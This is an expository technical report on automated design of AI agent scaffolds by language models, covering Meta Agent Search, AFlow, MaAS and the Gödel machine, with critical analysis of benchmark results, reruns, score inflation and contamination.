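# Language models that design and improve AI agents

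## Scaffolds, frozen models and the search for a better agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. An agent is a system that pursues a given task over several steps, choosing actions, using tools and reacting to the results. The software that turns a language model into an agent is called a scaffold (or, in many papers from 2026, a "harness"). It sends the model instructions, carries out the actions specified in the model's replies, and feeds back the results. People wrote the early scaffolds by hand. Since 2024, researchers have also had language models write them. A model drafts an agent's code, a test measures how well the agent works, and the model writes another version based on the score. Some of these systems write agents for other models, and some rewrite their own code.

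### One bug, two ways of using a model

SymPy, a Python library for algebra, once had a function called kernS that crashed on the input (2\*x)/(x-1) because it read a variable named kern before assigning it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reprints the bug report. Suppose someone pastes the report into a language model and asks for a fix. The model may well guess correctly that some path through the function skips the assignment, and it may suggest a plausible patch. But it has not seen the file and cannot run anything, and the exchange ends after one answer, so a person has to notice if the patch is wrong.

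The same model can also run inside a short program that sends it the bug report and a list of permitted commands, such as opening a file, editing one, or running Python. The model replies with a command to open the file that defines kernS. The program executes the command, appends the file's text to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the model replies with an edit, and then with a command to try the failing input. If this produces a different error, the model may revise the edit in its next reply. The program stops when a reply marks the job as finished or when it reaches a step limit.

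Each call still takes in text and returns text, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. The loop keeps the work going, the tools connect the model to real code, and the growing conversation serves as memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a scaffold as the system that "enables a model to act as an agent", and points out that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together.

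### Weights and scaffold as a pair

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, put this into notation. An agent is a pair:

$$A = (\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (p, m, \mathcal{T}, g)$$

θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers set in training, and Σ for the scaffold. The scaffold consists of prompts p, memory m (with the rules for storing and retrieving it), tools 𝒯, and control logic g, such as the loop, the step limit and any safety checks. Ren and colleagues exclude a task's temporary state from the pair (θ, Σ). If an agent learns during a repair which folder holds kernS, its Σ stays the same, because that knowledge disappears when the task ends. Σ changes if the agent saves a note for all later tasks or gains a new search tool.

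An agent can improve in two ways. Further training changes the model's weights, θ, but is slow and expensive. Editing the scaffold, Σ, changes only the software around the model. This is faster and easier to undo. Most work on the automated design of agents edits only the scaffold, and a model whose weights stay fixed in this way is called a frozen model.

In 2024, changing the scaffold Σ alone could greatly improve an agent. OpenAI noted that GPT-4 scored 2.7% on SWE-bench Lite, a set of software bugs to repair, with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. Changing the scaffold makes much less difference with current models. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three production scaffolds and repeated runs with nothing changed to see how much the results varied by chance. Where they had enough tasks to bound the difference between two scaffolds, they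 could rule out differences larger than 2 to 5 points, and swapping the scaffold changed about as many outcomes as running the same one again. One of the three, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command-line tool and does nothing to manage the length of the conversation, yet it performed about as well as the other two, which are full products. With Claude Opus 5.5, each scaffold solved between 93% and 95% of the 391 tasks on which Liu and Han compared them.

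There were exceptions. OpenCode, one of the full products, trailed mini-SWE-agent by 8 to 9 points with one model and led it by 14 with another, though the lead was measured on only 45 hard tasks. The number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) used per solved task also varies far more than the success rate. With the model held fixed, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found differences of 0 to 8 points in tasks solved, but up to a fortyfold difference in tokens per solved task. A scaffold can still matter a lot when the model has little context to work with. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two configurations of one scaffold. The configuration that shortened old tool results and intervened when work stalled produced 72 complete solutions out of 169, compared with 43 for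 the other.

These results are consistent with each other if a scaffold helps most when it makes up for something the model lacks, whether skill or space. Large gains from a search may then partly reflect the limits of the original model, since many of the best-known searches started from quite limited models.

### Searching for a better scaffold

Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, describe the automated design of agents as an optimization problem with three parts. The search space is the set of agents that the method is able to write down. The search algorithm determines which candidate to try next. The evaluation function turns a candidate's behaviour into a score, usually the share of benchmark tasks it solves. With the model frozen, and in the notation above, the aim is to find

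$$\Sigma^{*} = \arg\max_{\Sigma \in S} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{score}(\theta, \Sigma, \mathrm{task}_i)$$

where S is the search space and the n tasks are the ones that guide the search. For the bug-fixing agent, S might be every possible edit to the little program with the loop. One candidate would be a version that always reruns the failing input before it finishes, and its score would be the share of, say, 50 bugs that it repairs.

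Each part limits the result. PromptBreeder, an earlier system that Hu and colleagues use as an example, varies only the text of prompts, so it cannot produce an agent with a different workflow. A search algorithm that keeps refining its best candidate may settle on a mediocre design, while one that keeps trying new designs may never improve any of them. Hu and colleagues allow the evaluation function to include cost, speed or safety as well as success, but the search does not protect any quality that the function leaves out.

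"Automated Design of Agentic Systems" proposed letting the search space S be the set of all programs in a general-purpose language. It demonstrated the idea with Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed model programs one new agent after another in Python. Python is Turing-complete, meaning that with enough time and memory a Python program can carry out any computation that any computer can. A scaffold is a computation that calls a language model along the way, so every computable scaffold, whatever its prompts, tools and memory, corresponds to some Python program in S.

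This claim is about what the space contains and doesn't help anyone find anything in it. There are roughly 10^1978 strings of 1,000 printable characters. Almost none are valid programs, few of the valid ones do anything useful with a model, and real scaffolds are often much longer. One can't reliably sort good candidates from bad by reading the code, either. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide from a program's text whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. In practice, somebody has to run each candidate on many tasks, which costs money. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code generated 80 candidates in a run that took about two weeks.

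The designer, the model that writes the candidates, has learned from a huge amount of human code and tends to produce programs that resemble working ones. Eighty random candidates would be hopeless in a space of that size. Hu and colleagues give the designer's training on code as a reason for searching in code rather than in a special-purpose notation. They also supply ready-made functions for tasks like calling a model, since starting from nothing is possible in theory but inefficient in practice. Relying on what the designer has learned probably biases the search towards designs that people have already published, so the space may contain agents that no designer would think to write.

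### What the scores measure

Two benchmarks recur throughout this work. Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from an issue that developers resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and has to edit the code. Two groups of tests, both hidden from the agent, then grade the result. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed; for kernS, the test checks that the function now returns 2\*x/(x-1). Tests in the second group passed before the repair and must still pass, which catches repairs that break something else. OpenAI had 93 developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three developers per task, and removed every task in which at least one of them found a serious flaw. It drew the final 500 from the remaining tasks.

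The Polyglot benchmark consists of 225 of the hardest exercises from the teaching site Exercism, spread over C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust, according to Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot*. The agent mostly writes a solution from scratch in one file, whereas a SWE-bench task may require tracing a fault through many files. Polyglot's public leaderboard allows a second attempt after showing the errors from the first. Zhang and colleagues allowed only one attempt, so their scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

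Both benchmarks count a solution as correct when it passes the tests, so their scores are only as reliable as those tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently, which found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. Every leading model the company examined could also recite details of some tasks or their solutions, evidently from training data. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which also needed repairs. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) fixed or removed 480 of its 731 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 that remain. The gains reported on SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and 2025 therefore come from a time when models left far more tasks unsolved.

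Searching over many agents also inflates the best one's score. Suppose 25 agents each have a 50% chance of solving any given task, and each tries the same 20 tasks once. If their successes are independent, the best of the 25 will solve about 14 tasks on average. A researcher who reports that agent's score will typically give about 70% for an agent whose true rate is 50%. The remedy is to test the winner again on held-out tasks, which were not used to guide the search or choose the winner. In an experiment on visual puzzles, Hu and colleagues searched with 20 questions and reported results on 60 others. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from one coding benchmark and ran it on the other.

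The frozen model may have seen a task's solution in training even if the task was held out from the search, and no split of the benchmark can correct for that. Comparing two scaffolds around the same model removes part of the problem, because any solutions the model memorized are available to both, though one scaffold may elicit them better than the other.

### Proof before change: the Gödel machine

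Much older than any of these systems is the idea of a program that demands proof before it changes itself. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a machine whose initial software has two parts, one that deals with the environment and one that searches for proofs. The software also contains axioms, formal statements that describe the hardware, the initial code itself, what is known about the environment, and a utility function u, for instance the reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The proof searcher goes through pairs of a possible rewrite and a possible proof until it proves a statement of this form:

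$$u(\text{make this rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is})$$

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine rewrites its software only after proving that switching now is better than leaving the code as it is. The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher. The condition is strict because a machine that leaves its code alone keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later, so the proof must show that switching now beats waiting for any such alternative. From this Schmidhuber derives a theorem that each change is globally optimal, given the utility function and provided that the axioms are consistent.

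The guarantee covers only improvements that the machine can prove are worthwhile. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to skip any improvement whose benefit is unprovable in this way. A real machine also has to skip those whose proofs are too long for its time and memory. Schmidhuber accepts both limits but replies that the proof may still be easy in many useful cases. For example, it can be possible to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worthwhile without calculating the exact utility of making the change or not.

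For agents built on language models, the problem starts earlier, with the axioms. A proof that a new tool will help would need premises about how a network with billions of weights responds to the tool's description on tasks nobody has yet specified, and no one has such premises. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent but may confuse it if the tool suits one project's set-up and the agent is working in another. They conclude that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions, so their Darwin Gödel Machine tries each change on a benchmark instead. This makes the search possible but gives up the guarantee, because a benchmark score covers only the tasks in the test, while a proof would have covered the machine's whole future, including later rewrites.

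### The question at stake

In all of these methods, a language model writes an agent as text, which does nothing until someone runs it. A developer could keep a capable model non-agentic, so that it answers requests but has no loop, no tools and at most weak goals of its own. If that model can supply the code for a working agent when asked, does keeping it non-agentic prevent agents? This question does not depend on runaway self-improvement, which existing studies do not establish, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Keeping the model non-agentic might prevent agents if only designers that are themselves agents, with tools and many rounds of trial and error, can produce working ones, but it might not if one good answer is enough. The experiments provide evidence on what the designer had to do to get a working result and how far the resulting agent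 could act without further help.

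## A fixed model that programs new agents: Meta Agent Search

Hu and colleagues published Meta Agent Search in August 2024 and presented it the next year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The designer, GPT-4o, writes agents in Python that run on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. Neither model's weights change. An ordinary script runs each agent, scores it and sends the designer its next prompt. The designer can't edit that script or its own instructions, so, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it doesn't modify itself.

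### What the designer writes

Hu and colleagues supply a framework of ready-made functions that is less than 100 lines long. Its main component is a module, which represents a model in a given role, such as "Physics Expert". The module builds a prompt from an instruction and some inputs, and returns labelled fields such as "thinking" and "answer". The designer writes a single function, called "forward", that receives a task and returns an answer. The function can run any Python code to produce that answer.

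The simplest useful version prompts one module to think step by step before answering, a standard technique called chain-of-thought. Hu and colleagues also give the designer a longer example that implements a hand-made design called Self-Refine. One module answers the question and another criticizes the answer. A loop passes the criticism back to the first module up to five times, stopping early if the critic marks the answer as correct.

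The framework tells every module to reply in JSON, a format of labelled fields that programs can read easily. The instruction ends with a demand, in capital letters, that no field be missing. This formatting requirement may have affected the results a good deal.

### One round of the search

The script keeps an archive of every agent's code and score, starting with hand-made agents such as chain-of-thought and Self-Refine. Each round, it sends the designer a description of the test with a sample question, the framework's code, examples of common programming mistakes, and the whole archive. The prompt asks for "interestingly new agents" that will score well, and encourages the designer to borrow ideas from the archive and from research papers.

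The designer replies with its reasoning, a name for the agent, and the code, in that order. It then does two passes of self-reflection. In the first, it compares its proposal with the archive, judges whether the proposal is new enough, and looks for errors and possible improvements. It can also drop the idea and propose another. In the second, it checks the code again against the list of common mistakes.

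The script then runs the agent on the validation questions, which guide the search. If the code crashes, the script sends the error message back for repair, up to five times. Once the agent works, the script adds it to the archive with its score, and the next round begins.

A round therefore takes three calls to the designer if nothing goes wrong and eight at most, so a search of 30 rounds takes between 90 and 240. The designer gets error messages and scores, but no record of which questions an agent got wrong or how. Hu and colleagues list this as a weakness. The script also doesn't pick a parent for the next agent. The designer may build on anything in the archive or ignore it, and the prompt encourages new designs more than refinements of good ones.

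Running code that a model has just written is risky. Hu and colleagues thought these models were highly unlikely to write overtly malicious code but might still write faulty code that was destructive. They ran the agents in isolated containers, inspected the code by hand, and put a warning in their public repository.

### The best agent for grid puzzles

One experiment used ARC, a collection of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle has three example pairs of input and output grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The agents had to write the rule as a Python program. The framework gave them two extra functions, one to try a program on the examples and one to run it on the new grid. Hu and colleagues ran 25 rounds with 20 validation puzzles and tested the agents on 60 others.

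The designer named the best agent "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". The agent first calls GPT-3.5 five times to get five candidate programs, tests them on the examples, and discards any that solve none. For each remaining program, one call writes "human-like" feedback and three others write comments in the role of experts in efficiency, readability and simplicity. The agent then has GPT-3.5 revise the program using these comments and the results on the examples, and does this three times. Finally, it ranks the programs by how many examples they solve and gives the top three to a last call, which writes the program that produces the answer.

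The agent resembles a software team reviewing its code, but its implementation makes it doubtful that the reviewers account for the score. To "avoid redundancy", the agent splits all the feedback into separate words and puts them into a Python set, which keeps one copy of each word and loses their order. The call that revises the program therefore gets the reviewers' advice and the test results as unordered words. A revision also replaces the earlier program if it solves even one example, so a worse program can replace a better one. And ARC gives no credit for efficiency or readability. The five varied attempts and the trial on the examples probably account for most of the score, though confirming this would require removing the parts one by one.

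This agent does react to what happens when it runs a program. The "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent", which the designer wrote for a science test, makes the same sequence of calls for every question. Four experts answer, three critics comment on each answer, the experts revise, and a final call decides. That is closer to a fixed procedure than to an agent as this report uses the word. Hu and colleagues define "agent" more broadly, and acknowledge that they tested only single-step question answering. Their experiments are therefore mostly evidence about how to arrange calls to a model, and much less about how to build an agent that can carry out a long task.

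### Results on four question-answering tests

In the other experiments, Hu and colleagues ran a separate 30-round search on each of four tests. DROP asks questions about a passage, often ones that require counting or comparing. MGSM contains school mathematics problems in several languages. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GPQA has multiple-choice questions on graduate-level science. The searches on DROP, MGSM and MMLU each used 128 validation questions and 800 test questions. The GPQA search used 32 validation questions and 166 test questions, and each agent answered every question five times.

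| Test | Best hand-made agent | Optimized prompt only | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 65.8 ± 0.9 | 69.1 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 39.0 ± 3.4 | 30.6 ± 3.2 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 65.9 ± 3.2 | 67.6 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| Science (GPQA) | 31.6 ± 3.2 | 32.9 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except on DROP, where they measure word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. The leads of 13.6 points in reading and 14.4 in mathematics are far larger than the margins of error. On MMLU and GPQA the leads are 3.7 and 3.0 points and the intervals overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish an improvement there. An existing method that changed only the prompt came within 2 points of the discovered agents on both.

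The margin for GPQA is also too small. A margin of ±3.2 is about right for 830 independent answers, but these were five answers to each of 166 questions, and a model that gets a question wrong once is likely to get it wrong again. The true margin could be as large as ±7.

Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge to answer many of the questions in MMLU and GPQA, and that no arrangement of calls can supply it. In reading and school mathematics, the model usually knows enough but makes slips, which another call may catch. They expected the knowledge problem to shrink as models improved. That seems right, but better models also make fewer slips, so the scaffold has less to correct.

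The intervals estimate how one finished agent's score would vary with the choice of test questions. They don't account for chance in the search itself, and a second search might have found a quite different agent. Hu and colleagues also ran the searches with an empty archive. In mathematics, the resulting agent scored 67.5, compared with 53.4 from the search that began with hand-made designs. The empty start did clearly worse in reading (73.9) and slightly worse on the other two tests. The researchers suggest that the hand-made designs had narrowed the exploration in mathematics, but chance could also explain the difference. The 14.1-point gap between the two versions of the method is about as large as the method's lead over the best hand-made agent.

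### More calls, and a handicap from JSON

The discovered agents often call the model many more times than the hand-made agents do. Chain-of-thought takes one call. Self-consistency, which collects five answers and combines them, takes five or six, and Self-Refine takes at most 11. The discovered peer-review agent takes 21. The discovered ARC agent makes six calls plus seven for each program that remains after the first trial, or 41 if all five remain. But the "Verified Multimodal Agent", from the mathematics search, uses only three calls to describe the problem in a "visual" form, check the description and solve the problem.

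This makes it hard to separate a better design from more attempts. The search scored agents only on accuracy, so nothing discouraged agents that made many calls, and the comparison with hand-made agents doesn't hold the number of calls equal. But extra calls alone can't explain everything. Self-consistency made at least five times as many calls as chain-of-thought and scored 28.2 on MGSM, while chain-of-thought scored 28.0. The extra calls have to do something useful, such as checking or revising.

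The searches cost about $500 for ARC and $300 for each of the other tests. Most of the money went to running candidate agents with GPT-3.5, since every candidate had to answer all the validation questions.

A more serious problem is that the hand-made agents' scores look too low. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Hu and colleagues report 34.9% for chain-of-thought with GPT-3.5 and 69.5% for their best discovered agent. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested the same version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K. A single call solved 76.0% of the problems when the model could reply in ordinary text, which is better than the best discovered agent. When the prompt specified JSON fields for the reasoning and the answer, the average fell to 49.3%, with large differences between prompts.

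The two sets of numbers aren't strictly comparable. The prompts differed, and Tam and colleagues extracted the final answers with another language model, which can handle more variation in format than a program that expects an exact one. But unreadable replies can't explain the drop Tam and colleagues measured, because only about 0.1% of GPT-3.5's JSON replies on GSM8K were unreadable. Asking for JSON without specifying the fields hardly lowered its score (74.7%). Having to fill in prescribed fields seems to have made the model reason worse.

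Newer evidence suggests that this depends heavily on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found that instructions to use JSON lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 28 points and GPT-4o's by 12. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three open models on GSM8K and found that asking for JSON made little difference or helped, but that using software to force each word of the reply to fit the format lowered accuracy by 1 to 25 points.

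The discovered agents ran on the same framework, so the JSON rule presumably lowered their accuracy too. But an agent with several rounds of checking has more chances to correct errors caused by the format. If the discovered agents did so, part of the measured gain comes from correcting those errors, and a person might have achieved the same gain by letting GPT-3.5 reason in plain text. A fair test would repeat the comparison in plain text with an equal number of calls for each agent.

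### Do the agents work elsewhere?

Hu and colleagues took the top three agents from the mathematics search and ran them unchanged on other tests. The best of them scored 69.5 on GSM8K, against 43.6 for the best hand-made agent, and 31.2 against 18.0 on GSM-Hard. Two easier mathematics tests left less room for improvement, with scores of 82.6 against 78.5 on one and 91.8 against 89.2 on the other. The search used MGSM, which consists of translated GSM8K problems, so the largest gain came on the test most similar to the one used in the search. The JSON rule also probably lowered the hand-made agents' scores on GSM8K.

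The three mathematics agents also seem to do well in reading, but they show no detectable benefit on MMLU or GPQA. In reading they scored between 70.4 and 71.9, better than any hand-made agent but well below the 79.4 of the agent designed for that test. On MMLU they scored 62.4, 64.8 and 67.0, against 65.9 for the best hand-made agent. Hu and colleagues count this as outperforming the hand-made designs, but only one of the three is ahead, by 1.1 points with a margin of error of about 3. The agent that was best at mathematics did worse on MMLU than all seven hand-made agents. On GPQA all three scored slightly below the best hand-made agent, with 28.6 to 29.9 against 31.6.

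The other kind of transfer keeps the task and changes the model inside the agent. Hu and colleagues did this with three agents from the ARC search:

| Agent | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best hand-made agent for each model | 8.0 | 6.3 | 23.0 | 39.3 |
| Structured Feedback and Ensemble | 13.7 | 5.0 | 30.0 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchical Committee Reinforcement | 13.3 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 39.7 |
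| Dynamic Memory and Refinement | 12.7 | 9.7 | 37.0 | 48.3 |

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* says that the discovered agents "consistently outperform" the hand-made ones. This is true with GPT-4o, and the leads of 7 to 14 points are good evidence that a scaffold found with one model can help another. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only the third agent is clearly ahead, and the other two are level with Self-Refine, a simpler design published earlier. With Claude 3 Haiku, the agent that scored highest on GPT-3.5 falls below Self-Refine.

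These three agents also had the best test scores with GPT-3.5, so those scores are probably somewhat inflated. If 25 equally good agents each had a true success rate of 10% and made five independent attempts at each of the 60 puzzles, the best score would be about 3 points too high on average. The best discovered agent's lead with GPT-3.5 is only 5.7 points. The new runs with other models remove most of this bias, but they use the same 60 puzzles, so an agent that happens to suit those puzzles may keep some of its advantage.

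Picking the best of 30 agents by their scores on an 800-question test would introduce a similar bias of about 3.5 points. That bias is too small to explain the lead in mathematics or reading, but it could explain nearly all of the lead on MMLU.

The agents' order with GPT-3.5 is reversed with every other model. Hu and colleagues also conclude from this reversal that GPT-3.5 is bad at judging its own answers and needs an elaborate feedback mechanism, while stronger models do better with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision. But the three GPT-3.5 scores are within 1 point of each other, which is too close to rank the agents. The top agent's elaborate feedback also reaches the model as a jumble of words, so that agent's score is poor evidence that GPT-3.5 needs such feedback.

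The choice of model mattered more than the search. A single chain-of-thought call to Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 25.3% of the puzzles, nearly twice as many as the best agent from the search solved with GPT-3.5.

### Reruns by other researchers

The large lead in mathematics shrank when El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) repeated the search in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*. They ran it three times on each of the four tests, chose each winner by its score on the questions that guided the search, and then tested it on separate questions. They also tried a version in which each of the designer's prompts contained only the seven hand-made designs and their scores, not the agents it had designed earlier.

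| Test | Best hand-made agent | Search with the full archive | Search without earlier discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 |
| Mathematics (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 |
| Many subjects (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 |

With the full archive, as in the original method, the gain in mathematics is 2.8 points, compared with the 14.4 that Hu and colleagues reported. The gain in reading shrank less, to about half the original. The hand-made agents score nearly the same in both studies, so the difference comes from the agents that the searches found. Results varied a lot between the three runs, so the original mathematics score of 53.4 may have come from a lucky search.

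The archive is supposed to let the designer learn from its earlier attempts, but the last column shows that the search did at least as well on all four tests without them. With only three runs, no single difference is certain, even the 10 points in mathematics. El and colleagues also tried a prompt with just the seven best agents so far. This raised scores on the questions that guided the search, but it averaged 55.2 on the separate test questions, about the same as the 55.9 with no earlier discoveries. They also found that the discovered agents tended to behave alike and rarely repaid their cost.

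If the archive adds nothing, Meta Agent Search amounts to asking a capable model for 30 designs, having it debug each one, and keeping the one that scores best in testing. This bears on whether a model must itself work as an agent to design agents. The gains apparently did not come from a long process of trial and error in which each agent builds on the last. But the designer did need error messages to repair its code, and the script had to test the candidates to find a good one.

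Meta Agent Search did less well in a rerun by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), whose paper *AFLOW* compared it with their own search method. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the designer and GPT-4o mini inside the agents. Over six tests, the agents from Meta Agent Search averaged 67.2, below both chain-of-thought (74.7) and a plain question with no scaffold (72.8). The agents did worst on difficult mathematics, scoring 35.4 against 48.8 for chain-of-thought, and on a set of programming exercises, scoring 53.4 against 71.8.

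These numbers need some caution because people promoting a rival method have little reason to get the best out of the older one. They are also odd, since Meta Agent Search normally starts with chain-of-thought in its archive and could return it if nothing better turned up. Either the winning agents did well on the validation questions and badly on the test, or the framework lowered the scores. JSON is an obvious possible cause, given how much it lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy in *Capacity, Not Format*.

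### The same tests with newer models

These results all come from models released in 2023 and 2024, and even then, switching to a better model was an easier way to raise scores than designing agents. According to OpenAI's *simple-evals*, a public set of benchmark programs and results, the version of GPT-4o that designed the agents scored 89.9 on MGSM, 83.7 on DROP, 87.2 on MMLU and 49.9 on GPQA with a simple prompt. It would have outscored the agents it designed for GPT-3.5 on every test if it had answered the questions itself.

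Hu and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to save money, but that reason had already weakened when their work appeared. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o mini* (July 2024) reports that its new small model scores 87.0 on MGSM and is more than 60% cheaper than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hu and colleagues mention the new model and expect it to give better results for a third of the cost. But switching to it without any search would have raised the mathematics score from 39 to 87, while the search had raised it to 53.

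By July 2025, when OpenAI stopped adding new models to its list of benchmark results, o3 at its highest setting had scored 92.0 on MGSM, 89.8 on DROP, 93.3 on MMLU and 83.4 on GPQA. OpenAI already considered MGSM and DROP, the two tests on which Meta Agent Search clearly succeeded, saturated for its newer models. A scaffold around o3 could add at most 8 points on MGSM.

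## Searching over workflows, and models trained to write an agent in one pass

An open-ended search like Meta Agent Search is expensive because it tests every candidate, so later researchers looked for cheaper methods. Some had the designer assemble agents from ready-made parts, which should leave fewer bad programs to test. Others trained a model to write a suitable program for each new question in one pass, without searching.

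Most of these papers call the product a workflow, meaning an arrangement of model calls written as code. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, who developed the search method AFlow, contrast workflows with autonomous agents, but the two overlap in practice. Some of the workflows below run code and retry when it fails, which makes them simple agents. Others, like the peer-review agent from Meta Agent Search, are fixed procedures.

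### AFlow: editing workflows made of ready-made parts

AFlow builds workflows from operators, which are functions that wrap one or more model calls. Ensemble picks the most consistent of several answers. Programmer has the model write Python and runs it, with up to three attempts if the code fails. Test runs code on example tests and asks the model to repair it if it fails. Others generate, format, review or revise an answer, and Custom sends the model whatever prompt the designer writes. The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also writes the Python code that connects the operators, but it can't change the model inside the workflow.

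The operators guide the designer more than they restrict it, because Custom takes any prompt and the connecting code can contain loops and conditions. The ready-made operators may not make much difference. When Zhang, Xiang and colleagues removed them in a search on GSM8K, the score fell from 93.5% to 93.1%, and the designer wrote its own version of Ensemble.

AFlow adapts Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play board games. These programs build a tree of possible moves and spend more time on the branches that have gone well. In AFlow's tree, each node is a complete workflow and each branch is an edit. Each round of the search has four steps.

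**Selection.** The script draws a parent at random from the three best workflows so far and the blank template that the search started with. Candidate *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, has this probability:

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

Here n is the number of candidates, λ is the weight given to choosing without regard to score, and α sets how strongly the score counts. In a search on MATH, a set of competition problems, the three best workflows after 14 rounds scored 55.1, 53.8 and 53.1, and the template scored 48.7. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4, and scores in percentage points, the best workflow has a 43% chance of becoming the parent and the template has an 8% chance. (The paper's appendix swaps the two values, which would make the chances 32% and 16%.) Because the template remains a candidate,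 the search can always start again from it.

In the expansion step, the designer gets the parent's code, a list of the edits it has already tried on that parent with their effects, and logs of questions the parent got wrong. It then makes one change. Meta Agent Search doesn't give its designer logs of wrongly answered questions.

**Evaluation.** The script runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the results.

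AFlow adds each edit, and whether it helped, to the parent's record, so the designer will see it the next time the script draws that parent. This is simpler than the method in a board-game program, where the result of a trial updates every node on the path back to the root.

The search stops after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows stay the same for five rounds.

In the record of the MATH search published by Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, the blank template scored 48.7%. The first edit added Programmer and a call that puts the answer into the format the grader expects, which raised the score to 52.4%. Two more edits brought it to 55.1% in round 5. Nothing in rounds 6 to 19 beat that, and three rounds scored zero, presumably because the code crashed.

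It's hard to tell how much of the later improvement is real. Judging by the designer's descriptions, it made the same edit to the round-2 workflow three times. The resulting workflows scored 52.8, 52.4 and 47.2, a spread about twice as large as the total gain from round 2 to round 5.

On separate test questions, with GPT-4o mini inside the workflows, the results were:

| Test | Plain question | Best hand-made method | AFlow |
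|---|---|---|---|
| Questions needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 68.1 | 69.2 | 73.5 |
| Reading (DROP) | 68.3 | 78.8 | 80.6 |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 87.0 | 91.6 | 94.7 |
| Coding (MBPP) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 83.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 92.7 | 92.8 | 93.5 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 48.6 | 50.8 | 56.2 |

AFlow averages 80.3, compared with 76.0 for the best single hand-made method. This lead of 4.3 points is the paper's headline improvement of 5.7%, which is a relative figure. The largest gain is on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where the best workflow writes three solutions, picks one, runs it on an example test, and attempts a repair if it fails. The hand-made methods in the comparison don't normally run code, so some of that gain probably comes from having a test to run, which a person could easily have added to those methods.

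A workflow can also let a cheap model replace an expensive one. GPT-4o mini with AFlow's workflow solved 94.7% of the HumanEval test problems for 5 cents in total, while GPT-4o with a plain question solved 93.9% for 64 cents. The difference in accuracy is a single problem out of about 131. The search for a workflow costs far more. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* reports that one AFlow search on MATH cost $22.50 and took about three hours, and *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports about $44 for 20 rounds on another task. If a HumanEval search cost $22.50, the savings would cover it after about 5,000 questions.

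### MaAS: a separate workflow for each question

AFlow uses one workflow for a whole benchmark, so an easy sum goes through the same steps as a hard proof. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MaAS, which instead learns a probability distribution over workflows and draws a new one for each question.

A MaAS workflow has up to four layers of operators, such as a single call, a debate between several calls, or a loop that alternates reasoning with tool use. A small neural network, the controller, receives a numerical summary of the question and the operators chosen so far, then scores every operator for the next layer. It adds operators to that layer, starting with the highest-scoring, until their scores total more than 0.3. The "exit" operator ends the design early. On two easy example questions, the controller selected "exit"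 at the second layer, with probabilities of 0.37 and 0.47.

To train the controller, a script draws four workflows for each training question, runs them, and gives workflow *k* this weight:

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda \, \frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

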